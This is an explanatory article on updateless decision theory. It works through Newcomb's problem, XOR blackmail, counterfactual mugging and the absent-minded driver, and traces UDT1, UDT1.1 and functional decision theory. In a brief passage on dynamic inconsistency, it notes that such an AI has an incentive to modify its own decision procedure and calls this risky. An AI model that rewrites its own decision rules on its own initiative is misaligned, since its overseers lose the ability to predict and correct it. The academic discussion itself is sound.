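# Updateless decision-making and its learning-theoretic formulation

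## Decision problems with predictors

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In most textbook cases, the agent's plans do not affect the facts it is betting on. For example, whether it rains tomorrow does not depend on who intends to carry an umbrella. Updateless decision-making is an approach to cases where the agent's plans do affect those facts, because somebody predicts what the agent would do and acts on the prediction. Its best-known form is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Later researchers, mainly Vanessa Kosoy, Alexander Appel and Brittany Gelb, have tried to specify such an agent by what it must be able to learn.

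Updateless decision-making and its learning-theoretic formulation both grew out of a few thought experiments about predictors. A good judge of character can often serve as the predictor, which need not be supernatural or even especially accurate. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that software is easy to predict, since other agents can copy or inspect its source code.

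### Expected utility, and two ways to compute it

In each of these problems, the agent takes an *action*, possibly after making an *observation*. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every possible sequence of observations, including those that never occur. Suppose an agent will see either a full box or an empty one, and can then take one box or two. It has two actions but four policies, because it can choose a different action for each observation.

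The agent's *prior* is the probability distribution it holds before it observes anything. *Conditioning* is the standard way to revise a prior. On observing x, the agent discards every possibility that x rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. An event A then has probability P(A | x) = P(A and x) / P(x). *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, measured in dollars in the problems below. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of utility times probability.

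Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing has utility 1 for her if she has studied and 5 if she has had fun instead, while failing has utility −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has had fun. If she treats her chance of passing as fixed, not studying looks better whether she passes or fails. That is obviously a mistake, because she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

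So the probabilities have to vary with the action, and the two standard theories differ over how. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write them in forms that differ by a single operator. With U for utility, x for what the agent has observed and E for expectation:

Evidential decision theory (EDT): take the action a that maximizes E[U | Obs = x, Act = a].

Causal decision theory (CDT): take the action a that maximizes E[U | Obs = x, do(Act = a)].

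An EDT agent conditions on its own action as it would on any other evidence. A CDT agent uses the do operator from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. The operator sets the action to a, recomputes everything causally downstream of the action, and leaves everything else unchanged.

For the student the two sums agree, because studying causes passing. They differ when an action is a sign of something it does not cause. Tobacco companies once suggested that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. Take someone who believes this, and who thinks cancer is 80% likely given that they smoke and 20% likely given that they don't. Let smoking be worth 1 and cancer −10. Under EDT, smoking has an expected utility of −7 and abstaining −2, so the agent abstains. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking adds 1 whether or not the agent has the gene. Schwarz finds the EDT verdict odd here, and cases like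 this are a large part of why CDT has followers, though problems with predictors look rather different.

### Newcomb's problem, with the box closed and open

The physicist William Newcomb invented his puzzle in 1960. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if it forecast one-boxing, or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing.

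An EDT agent takes one box. Given one-boxing, the million is there with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Given two-boxing, the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

A CDT agent takes both boxes. Box B was full or empty before the agent arrived, and the agent's choice cannot affect the probability p that it is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so the agent usually finds box B empty and gets $1,000. Philosophers have argued over the two answers for more than fifty years, and Schwarz sees no consensus in sight.

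If a CDT agent is offered a contract that binds it to take one box before the predictor has made its forecast, it will sign, because signing then causes the predictor to expect one-boxing and so causes the million to be there. By its own reasoning, the agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the contract, the difference between the two sums above. After the forecast, it would refuse the same contract even for free. An EDT agent also favours one-boxing in advance, but it hardly needs the contract, since it takes one box anyway.

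However, that depends on the box being closed. In an exercise by Schwarz, the predictor threatens to reveal the box's contents unless the agent pays £100,000, and the EDT agent ought to pay. It knows that it would take both boxes after seeing inside, whatever it saw, and that taking both would be strong evidence that the box is empty.

In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see inside the boxes. In the full-box version, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. If both boxes are full, a CDT agent takes both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An EDT agent also takes both because, as MacDermott and colleagues explain, it can already see the contents, so its choice gives it no further evidence about them.

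CDT and EDT agents will seldom find both boxes full. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, always taking both boxes is worth $11,000 on average, as before. Leaving the $1,000 behind when both boxes are full and taking it when box B is empty is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. With advance notice, both kinds of agent would commit to this second policy, but neither carries it out unless something binds it to do so.

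### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit devised a problem with the same structure but no boxes. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce this, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent is lying. For the agent, dying in the desert would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

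Once in the city, a CDT agent keeps the money because paying would now only lose it $1,000. An EDT agent also keeps it, because it already knows it is safe and "I have paid" would only be bad news. If the agent understands itself well enough to foresee this, it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it in the desert. If the driver is wrong 1% of the time about both payers and non-payers, a policy of paying costs 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 in expectation, while a policy of refusing costs $990,000. Any agent still in the desert would therefore strongly prefer to bind itself to pay.

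Yudkowsky and Soares regard this problem and the full-box version of transparent Newcomb as exactly equivalent, because in both a predictor gives a million to agents who would then give up a thousand. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and still take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains the difference. Refusing to pay a driver who has saved your life looks like a betrayal, and hardly anyone thinks of taking a box that way.

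### XOR blackmail

In the next problem, the CDT agent does well and the EDT agent does badly. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) introduced the problem with a story about a stock-trading program and a corporate scandal. The usual version now involves termites, and the figures here come from *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*.

There is a 1% chance that the agent's house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A perfect predictor, greedy but strictly honest, finds out whether the termites are there. It then sends the agent a letter if and only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and the agent will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. The letter explains all this. (XOR, "exclusive or", is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two".)

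Suppose the agent receives the letter. If it pays, the house must be free of termites, and the agent loses $1,000. If it refuses, the house must have termites, and the agent loses $1,000,000. So an EDT agent pays. A CDT agent refuses, because the house either had termites or didn't before the letter was written, and paying can't change that.

Refusing is the better policy when judged before any letter arrives. An agent that would pay gets the letter whenever its house is sound, which is 99% of the time, and when it has termites it gets no letter and suffers the damage. Its expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent that would refuse gets the letter only when it has termites, and its expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Paying does not prevent termites, and it adds $990 to the expected loss. The difference is larger in Soares and Fallenstein's original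 version, where the chance of the scandal is 0.4%, the loss is $150 million and the demand is $100 million. The expected loss there is $100.2 million for paying and $0.6 million for refusing.

An EDT agent can do this calculation before any letter arrives. The chance of termites is then 1% under either policy, so the agent would sign a contract binding it to refuse to pay. Once it has the letter, it would reject the same contract. In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail" because the sender threatens nothing. He notes that for an agent that refuses, the letter is a free and valuable warning about its termites.

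### Counterfactual mugging

An agent that pays Parfit's driver owes its life to the ride, but in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), an agent that pays gets nothing in return. Omega, a perfect predictor known to be honest, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains the arrangement and asks for the $100.

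Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, since then no money changes hands on either side of the coin. After the toss the agent conditions on tails. Heads drops to probability zero and the $10,000 drops out of the sum with it, which leaves −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. CDT and EDT agents both refuse. The action causes nothing good, and it isn't evidence of anything good either. (*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* swaps the faces of the coin, so that the agent pays on heads. Nothing else changes.)

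Nesov rules out two easy justifications for paying. He stipulates that the agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to build. He also stipulates that the coin falls the same way in almost all parallel worlds, if there are any, so the agent cannot justify paying by assuming that a parallel version of itself is collecting the money.

The remaining way out would be a *precommitment*, a step the agent takes in advance to make a later choice impossible or too expensive. In Nesov's example, the agent signs a contract with a third party under which it forfeits $1,000 if Omega asks for the $100 and doesn't get it. After tails, the agent must then lose either $100 or $1,000, so any CDT or EDT agent pays Omega. Omega predicts this, so the agent receives $10,000 on heads. The contract costs nothing if the agent honours it, and it raises the game's expected value from $0 to $4,950.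 Soares and Fallenstein note that a CDT agent would pay for the opportunity to precommit.

In Nesov's problem, the agent never had the chance to precommit, because it first hears of the game after the coin has landed. No contract exists, so whether Omega gets the $100 depends only on how the agent makes decisions. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Counterfactual mugging*, there is general agreement that an agent able to precommit should do so, and the dispute is entirely about what an agent should do if it did not.

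The table lists what each agent chooses on the spot beside the *ex ante optimal* policy, the one that is best in expectation before any observation. All values assume a perfect predictor.

| Problem | CDT agent | EDT agent | Ex ante optimal policy | Its value, against the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | two boxes | one box | one box | $1,000,000 against $1,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb, on seeing box B full | two boxes | two boxes | one box | $1,000,000 against $1,000 |
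| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | refuses | refuses | pay | −$1,000 against −$1,000,000 |
| XOR blackmail, on getting the letter | refuses | pays | refuse | −$10,000 against −$10,990 |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | refuses | refuses | pay | $4,950 against $0 |

Without a prior commitment, a CDT agent makes the choice it would have committed to in advance only in XOR blackmail, and an EDT agent does so only in Newcomb's problem with the closed box. In the other three problems, both agents would have paid in advance to prevent the choice they end up making.

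An *updateless* agent uses its prior to choose a policy before conditioning on anything it has observed, then takes the action that policy assigns to its observation. After tails, it gives Omega the $100 even though no contract forces it to. An *updateful* agent keeps the money because it first updates its beliefs on what it observed and then picks the best action under those beliefs.

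## When a plan made in advance beats choosing on the spot

Updateful and updateless agents do the same thing most of the time. Suppose half of all mornings are cloudy, and it rains on 60% of cloudy days and 10% of clear ones. Carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1, and getting soaked is a loss of 4. An updateful agent looks at the sky first. Under clouds, leaving the umbrella at home means an average loss of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the agent takes it. Under a clear sky, the average loss from leaving it is only 0.4, so the agent leaves it. An updateless agent compares the four policies before looking. Carrying the umbrella only under clouds has an average loss of 0.7, compared with 1 for always carrying it, 1.4 for never carrying it, and 1.7 for carrying it only under a clear sky. The updateless agent therefore carries it only under clouds, as the updateful agent does.

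### Why the two normally agree

The agreement follows from a short argument. Assume that the agent remembers everything it has seen and done, that it makes a limited number of decisions, and that each observation depends only on chance and the agent's past actions. Write h for a *history*, the record of observations and actions up to some decision. Write V(π) for the expected utility of a policy π, judged before any observation. Every possible course of events either passes through h or misses it, so

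V(π) = P(h) × E[U | h] + (the contribution of all courses of events that miss h).

Changing only the action that π assigns to h doesn't change P(h), because everything leading up to h has happened by the time the agent acts there. It doesn't change the contribution of the other courses of events either, since the agent takes this action only if it reaches h. Only E[U | h] can change, so if h has any chance of occurring, the action that is best given h is also the best one to write into the plan.

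To extend this from one history to the whole plan, let π* be the policy of an agent that takes the best action at every history, given how it will act afterwards. We can turn any other policy into π* by replacing its actions with those of π*, starting with the last decisions and working back to the first. No replacement lowers V, because π* takes the best action given the later decisions, which already match its own. So no policy has a higher V than π*.

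With perfect recall, a strategy is optimal if and only if the agent never reaches a point where it would do better to switch strategies. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) cite this as a well-known result in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*.

Economists speak of *dynamic consistency* when choices made in advance for a contingency still look right once it arises. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call it the primary justification for conditioning. Under expected utility, conditioning is the only way of revising probabilities that guarantees dynamic consistency.

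However, their definition compares the chosen plan only with plans that have the same consequences if the contingency does not arise. They need this restriction because someone who splits a fixed budget among bets on different events will always wish afterwards that they had bet it all on the event that happened, and that doesn't make the original bets a mistake. In counterfactual mugging, the definition doesn't compare paying after tails with refusing, because the two plans lead to different payoffs on heads.

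### What a predictor changes

When somebody predicts the agent, its policy can affect every part of the sum:

V(π) = P_π(h) E_π[U | h] + P_π(not h) E_π[U | not h].

An EDT agent at h compares only the values of E_π[U | h]. The table also gives the other quantities for counterfactual mugging, Transparent Newcomb and XOR blackmail. The predictor in Transparent Newcomb errs 1% of the time, and the predictors in the other two problems are perfect.

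| Problem, with h | Policy at h | P(h) | Expected utility given h | Expected utility given not h | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging, tails | pay | 0.5 | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| | refuse | 0.5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Transparent Newcomb, box B full | one box | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| | two boxes | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| XOR blackmail, letter arrives | pay | 0.99 | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
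| | refuse | 0.01 | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |

In counterfactual mugging, the policy leaves P(h) at 0.5 but changes the payoff in the other branch.

In Transparent Newcomb, both policies pay $1,000 when box B is empty, but a policy of taking both boxes cuts the chance of finding box B full from 0.99 to 0.01. In MacDermott and colleagues' causal graph of this problem, the agent's decision rule affects the payoff partly through the prediction, and conditioning on what is in the box blocks that path.

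In XOR blackmail, the policy changes both the chance of h and the payoff when h does not occur. This is because all of the termite damage falls in the branch with the letter if the agent would refuse, and in the branch without it if the agent would pay. An EDT agent holding the letter therefore counts the whole $1,000,000 against refusing and none of it against paying.

### A card game with no Omega

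*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a problem that is equivalent to counterfactual mugging but needs only two people and some cards, instead of an infallible being who tests people.

Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal probability, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If Bob believes the card is high with probability q, his expected loss is (1 − q)p² + q(1 − p)², which is smallest at p = q. So he does best by stating what he believes, while Alice wants him to believe the card is low.

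They play once, and Alice draws a low card. Bob reasons well about Alice, but he is in the next room and can't read her face. If she shows the card, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. If she hides it and Bob says 1/2, she loses 25¢. So if Alice chooses on the spot, she shows the card.

But if Alice shows only low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high. He then says 1 and she loses a dollar, so her average loss across the two cards is 50¢. If she never shows a card, Bob learns nothing and always says 1/2, which costs her 25¢ whichever card she holds. Her other two policies, showing every card or only the high ones, also let Bob identify the card every time, so they cost her 50¢ on average.

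Showing low cards only some of the time doesn't help either. If she shows a low card with probability r and never shows a high one, Bob thinks a hidden card is high with probability 1/(2 − r). Her expected loss is then 1/(2(2 − r)) dollars, which rises from 25¢ at r = 0 to 50¢ at r = 1.

This game has the same structure as counterfactual mugging. Alice's policy for low cards can't change the chance of drawing one. A policy of showing them saves her 25¢ when the card is low but costs her an extra 75¢ when it is high. Bob only needs to understand how Alice plays, which takes no special powers. Most people who keep secrets know someone who understands them this way. If a politician denies every false rumour and answers "no comment" to every true one, anyone who notices the pattern can tell which rumours are true.

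### The absent-minded driver

The argument for agreement also depends on perfect memory. Piccione and Rubinstein drop that requirement in a problem with no predictor. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same to him, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

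So he has to plan the same action for both. Exiting gets him 0 and continuing gets him 1, so he plans to continue. Then he reaches an intersection. Since he plans to pass both, he thinks this one is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than 1, so he wants to change his plan. But his preferences haven't changed, and he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection. His reasoning may also never settle, because if he is the kind of driver who exits, he must be at the first intersection, where he should continue.

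He can do better by randomizing. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The conflict remains, though. He always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so 60% of his visits to an intersection are to the first one. Suppose that on arriving he can reset his probability of continuing to q, both here and at any later intersection. He then expects

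0.6 × (4q − 3q²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3q).

This is 1.6 if he keeps to q = 2/3 and is highest, at 1.8, when q = 1/3. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every intersection averages only 1, so the apparent improvement would leave him with a quarter less than the original plan.

The driver goes wrong because he can visit two intersections in a single drive. He counts drives that reach the second intersection twice in his sum, and their number depends on the probability he is choosing. This differs from the problem with predictors, since he is certain to reach an intersection and so there is no other branch for his choice to affect. Grove and Halpern noticed another symptom, which Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) discuss in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics. In the bar, the driver would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but at an intersection he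 would turn it down.

Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox. They say the driver controls only what he does at the intersection where he is, and must treat his behaviour at the other one as given. Suppose he would continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, because going on from the first intersection yields 2 on average. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

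The arithmetic is right, but Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver should expect a change of mind to apply only once when he will face identical circumstances later. If he assumes it applies at both intersections, the only plan he would never want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9. That plan is worth about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he could have had. They have no firm view on how to resolve the conflict, although they think committing to the best advance plan is obviously the right rule of behaviour.

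A predictor can put an agent in the driver's position. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the agent, and the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it thinks each equally likely, even a CDT agent takes one box. Taking one box has an even chance of causing the predictor to add $1,000,000 and an even chance of giving up $1,000, so it gains $499,500 on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine how far this idea extends. When the predictor's behaviour depends smoothly on the agent's policy, they can assign beliefs about which copy the agent is that make the ex ante optimal policy acceptable to CDT. When the dependence has sudden jumps, in some problems no reasonable beliefs of this kind will always do so.

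### Dynamic inconsistency and the urge to self-modify

An agent is *dynamically inconsistent* if, given the chance to commit early, it would sometimes strictly prefer a different choice from the one it makes when the time comes. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, gives a human example. Some people value a reward in inverse proportion to its delay. They find $100 in one week as good as $200 in two weeks, but they much prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. As the year runs out, that preference reverses. Their tastes shift as the date approaches, and a different way of discounting the future would remove the inconsistency. In counterfactual mugging, the agent wants money just as much after the coin toss as before, but its choice changes because it no longer gives any weight to the possibility of heads.

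Whether a CDT agent commits also depends on when it gets the offer. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent. Before the scan, a CDT agent would commit to paying, since the commitment causes a favourable prediction. After the scan it would refuse, even if nobody has yet seen the coin. An EDT agent would still commit then, as long as it takes its choice to be evidence about what the scan showed. Cooper and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on the agent's DNA at birth. A CDT agent would then see no point in committing to one box at any time in its life.

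An updateful agent that sees such a problem coming early enough can calculate what it will do at h and how much it will lose as a result. It now regards that loss as avoidable, so it should pay to bind itself, up to $4,950 in counterfactual mugging. Alice should pay up to 25¢ for a way to convince Bob that she won't show her card. A contract covers only the game it was written for, but an agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure could protect itself against a whole class of future problems by adopting a rule that carries out the policy it now thinks best, whatever it later observes.

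An updateful agent therefore has reason, by its own standards, to stop being fully updateful. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT because they expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use. The philosophers Burgess and Joyce, who defend CDT, accept the inconsistency and hold that it is rational. The wiki entry also raises the practical worry that a dynamically inconsistent AI has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties an agent would keep if it had the chance to change them, and works through several versions of updateless decision theory.

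Self-modification doesn't make an agent fully updateless, though. A CDT agent would drop CDT for future dilemmas but keep using it in any that have already begun. People on LessWrong call the resulting agent "son of CDT", and an EDT agent would become "son of EDT". *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (Stastny, 2023) compares what the two would do if Omega made its prediction before they modified themselves and asked for the money afterwards. Son of CDT refuses to pay, because the modification can't have caused the earlier prediction. Son of EDT may pay, because the modification is evidence about what Omega predicted.

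Soares and Fallenstein describe a case where this limit harms the agent. A rogue researcher has obtained an agent's original source code and is deciding whether to deploy a virus and demand money. The agent can still rewrite itself so that it would never pay. If it were the kind of agent that makes this change, the researcher could tell from the original code and would leave it alone. But a CDT agent sees no causal link between rewriting itself now and what the researcher concludes from the old code, so it leaves the weakness in place, as does any successor it would choose to build. Soares and Fallenstein find that EDT is unstable under self-modification for similar reasons.

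An agent that wanted to make every useful commitment in advance presumably couldn't think through all the possible ones at the moment it came into existence, as Wyeth (2025) points out in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. It would have to work out later which commitments would have been worth making, and then act as if it had made them.

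## Updateless decision procedures

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 LessWrong post, Wei Dai proposed a procedure that lets an agent act on the commitments it would have wanted to make, without having to think of them in advance. Yudkowsky had talked about a "timeless decision theory" on the site but hadn't published it, so Dai combined ideas from the forum with a few of his own. Dai now calls the result UDT1, the first version of updateless decision theory. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits Nesov as co-inventor.

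### How UDT1 chooses

Dai treats the agent as a program. It has its own source code S and a string of bits X, which holds all its memories and sensory data. It must return a string Y as its decision.

If the agent's program S returns Y on input X instead of some other string Z, any program that runs S on X will receive Y. An agent that knows the rest of that program can work out what happens next. Dai also counts less direct consequences. If a program contains other code that always gives the same output as S, or only the first bit of S's output, then what S returns on X also determines what that code returns. The theory treats predictors in this way, so Omega's forecast depends on what S returns even if Omega made it long before the agent had to choose.

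The physical universe, on this view, is one more program with S running somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program, so it has a list of candidates P₁, P₂, and so on, the *world-programs*. An *execution history* Eᵢ is a full record of what happens when Pᵢ runs. The agent's utility function U gives a number to each sequence of histories E = (E₁, E₂, …), with one history for each program. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, U is a weighted sum:

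U(E) = w₁u₁(E₁) + w₂u₂(E₂) + …

The weights w play the part of a prior over world-programs. (Which prior the agent should have is a question of its own.)

The agent is also unsure how the programs will run, because it can't work out all the consequences of its choice. Dai therefore gives it a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine M that supplies the missing probabilities. In the notation of McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the procedure on receiving X is as follows:

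1. For each possible output Y, suppose that S returns Y on input X. Use M to assign a probability M(X, Y, E) to each sequence of histories E.
2. Compute the expected utility of Y, which is Σ_E M(X, Y, E) U(E).
3. Return the Y for which this sum is highest.

The agent never conditions its weights on X. If a world-program never gives S the input X, and nothing in it depends on what S would return on X, then it adds the same amount to the sum for every Y, so the agent can ignore it when choosing Y. An updateful agent would rule out every program that never gives S the input X. The two agents can therefore choose differently when such a program contains a forecast of how S would respond to X.

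Dai models counterfactual mugging with one program that takes the coin's face as an input, which is equivalent to two world-programs of equal weight. The agent starts with $100 in each. In the tails program, S receives the input "tails", and the agent loses its $100 if S returns "pay". In the heads program, Omega predicts what S would return on "tails" and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pay". (Dai's version swaps heads and tails.) With a perfect predictor, paying is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, and refusing is worth $100. The agent pays after tails because its output still affects the heads program, which keeps its weight of one half.

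Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor for the agent to pay. Let a be the probability M gives to Omega predicting "pay" if S returns "pay", and b the probability of the same prediction if S refuses. Paying raises the expected prize by 0.5 × $10,000 × (a − b) and has an expected cost of 0.5 × $100, so the agent pays whenever a − b is more than 0.01.

Dai also shows that the procedure can reproduce ordinary learning. Suppose someone draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. The agent gives equal weight to every order in which the balls could come out and never revises those weights. But its answer after two red balls affects its score only in the orders that begin with two reds,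 and the next ball is red in three eighths of those. The best answer is therefore 3/8, the same as an agent that conditions on the draws would give.

### The copies that cannot coordinate

Dai found a flaw in UDT1 and repaired it in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* in February 2010. In his example, two copies of an agent are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and then chooses option A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

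Copy 1 runs UDT1 on the input "1" and compares A with B. The payoff also depends on what S returns on the input "2", so M must assign probabilities to that output. If M assigns A and B equal probability, both of copy 1's options have the same expected utility. If M instead predicts that the copies will choose alike, because they run the same code in matching situations, both options have an expected utility of zero. The options tie in either case, and a tie-breaking rule such as "take the first option in the alphabet" makes both copies choose the same option, so they get nothing.

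Some versions of M produce the right result. If M assigns high probability to S returning A on "1" and B on "2", copy 1 picks A because it expects copy 2 to pick B, and copy 2 picks B for the same reason. But whoever built that M had already solved the problem, and UDT1 includes no instructions for finding such an M.

The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a case that doesn't depend on ties. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. Let p be the probability M assigns to the simulated answer being $10. Asking for $10 is then worth $10 × p, and asking for $20 is worth $20 × (1 − p), so the agent asks for $10 if p is above two thirds. It does the same when the coin lands the other way, so M's prediction is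 correct and the agent has no reason to change its choice.

An agent can safely choose its output for each input separately when its expected utility splits into separate terms, one for each input. This works for the umbrella decision because what the agent does under clouds has no effect on clear mornings. It also works for counterfactual mugging, where only the response to tails matters. With the copies, however, the value of choosing A on "1" depends on the output for "2". The argument that ordinary plans agree with on-the-spot choices doesn't apply here, because it works back from the last decision to the first, and neither copy decides after the other.

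### UDT1.1

In the repaired version, UDT1.1, the agent chooses a whole input-output map f, which assigns an output to every input it might receive. In other words, f is a policy. M now gives the probability M(f, E) that the histories would be E if the agent implemented f. The agent first computes

f* = argmax over f of Σ_E M(f, E) U(E),

where "argmax" means the f that makes the sum largest. Then it looks at its input X and returns f*(X). McAllister points out that an agent that remembers f* never has to do another expected-utility calculation.

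The copies have four possible maps. The two that give the same option to both numbers are worth nothing, and the two that give different options are each worth $20 in total. The best two maps still tie, but both copies do this calculation before using their numbers, so any fixed tie-breaking rule leads them to the same map. If the rule picks "A on 1, B on 2", copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. In the coin case, the agent compares the four maps in the same way and asks for $20 on both faces.

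In counterfactual mugging, a map's value depends only on the action it assigns to tails. Every map that assigns paying is worth $5,050, and every map that assigns refusing is worth $100. So f*("tails") is "pay", as under UDT1.

UDT1.1 departs from standard game theory in how it treats threats. Suppose somebody threatens to hunt down anyone who steals from them. After a small theft, carrying out the threat would only add to their loss. Game theorists usually rule out such a plan because they accept only *subgame-perfect* plans, which remain best at every point the game could reach. UDT1.1 has no such condition. If thieves rarely steal from people who carry out their threats, the owner seldom has to follow through, and the policy of doing so can be the best one according to the prior.

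A common complaint about problems with predictors is that they reward an agent for how it thinks rather than what it does. Arbital describes which problems would count as fair for different decision theories. For an updateless theory, the payoff may depend on what the agent would do given any sense input, including inputs it never receives. For an updateful version of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the payoff may depend only on what the agent does given the input it receives. Counterfactual mugging is fair by the first standard and unfair by the second, because an agent that sees heads gets the $10,000 based on what it would have done after seeing tails.

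### Separating the prior from the rule of dependence

UDT1.1 combines choosing a policy using the prior with a view about what depends on that choice. For Dai, this includes every computation whose result is logically tied to S. An agent can adopt either idea without the other.

MacDermott and colleagues separate the two with an extended causal graph. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. A *mechanised* graph adds a second node for each variable, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which is its policy in problems with a single decision.

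An agent that evaluates policies but still conditions on its observations isn't updateless. After seeing a full box in Transparent Newcomb, it would value a policy of taking both boxes $1,000 higher than a policy of taking only the full one.

An *updateless EDT* agent conditions on having a certain policy, while an *updateless CDT* agent intervenes on its policy with the do operator. Yudkowsky and Soares's *functional decision theory* (FDT) resembles updateless CDT, but an FDT agent treats its choice as fixing the output of its decision function wherever anything computes that function. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as an intervention in a "logical-causal" model, where arrows represent logical dependence as well as physical causation.

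The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma distinguishes FDT from updateless CDT. Two agents with identical source code must each cooperate or defect. Each does best by defecting while the other cooperates, next best if both cooperate, worse if both defect, and worst by cooperating while the other defects. An updateless CDT agent treats its policy as a physical fact about itself, so it reasons that changing its policy would not change its twin's. It defects, because defecting is better whatever the twin does. An FDT agent treats its policy as the output of the shared code in every copy, so it expects its twin to make the same choice, and it cooperates.

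The table gives the resulting six theories, with Act for the agent's action, Obs for its observation and π for its policy.

| Theory | What the agent maximizes | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U \| Act, Obs] | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | E[U \| do(Act), Obs] | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | E[U \| do(Act), Obs], logical model | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
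| Updateless EDT | E[U \| π] | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E[U \| do(π)] | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | E[U \| do(π)], logical model | one box | one box | cooperate |

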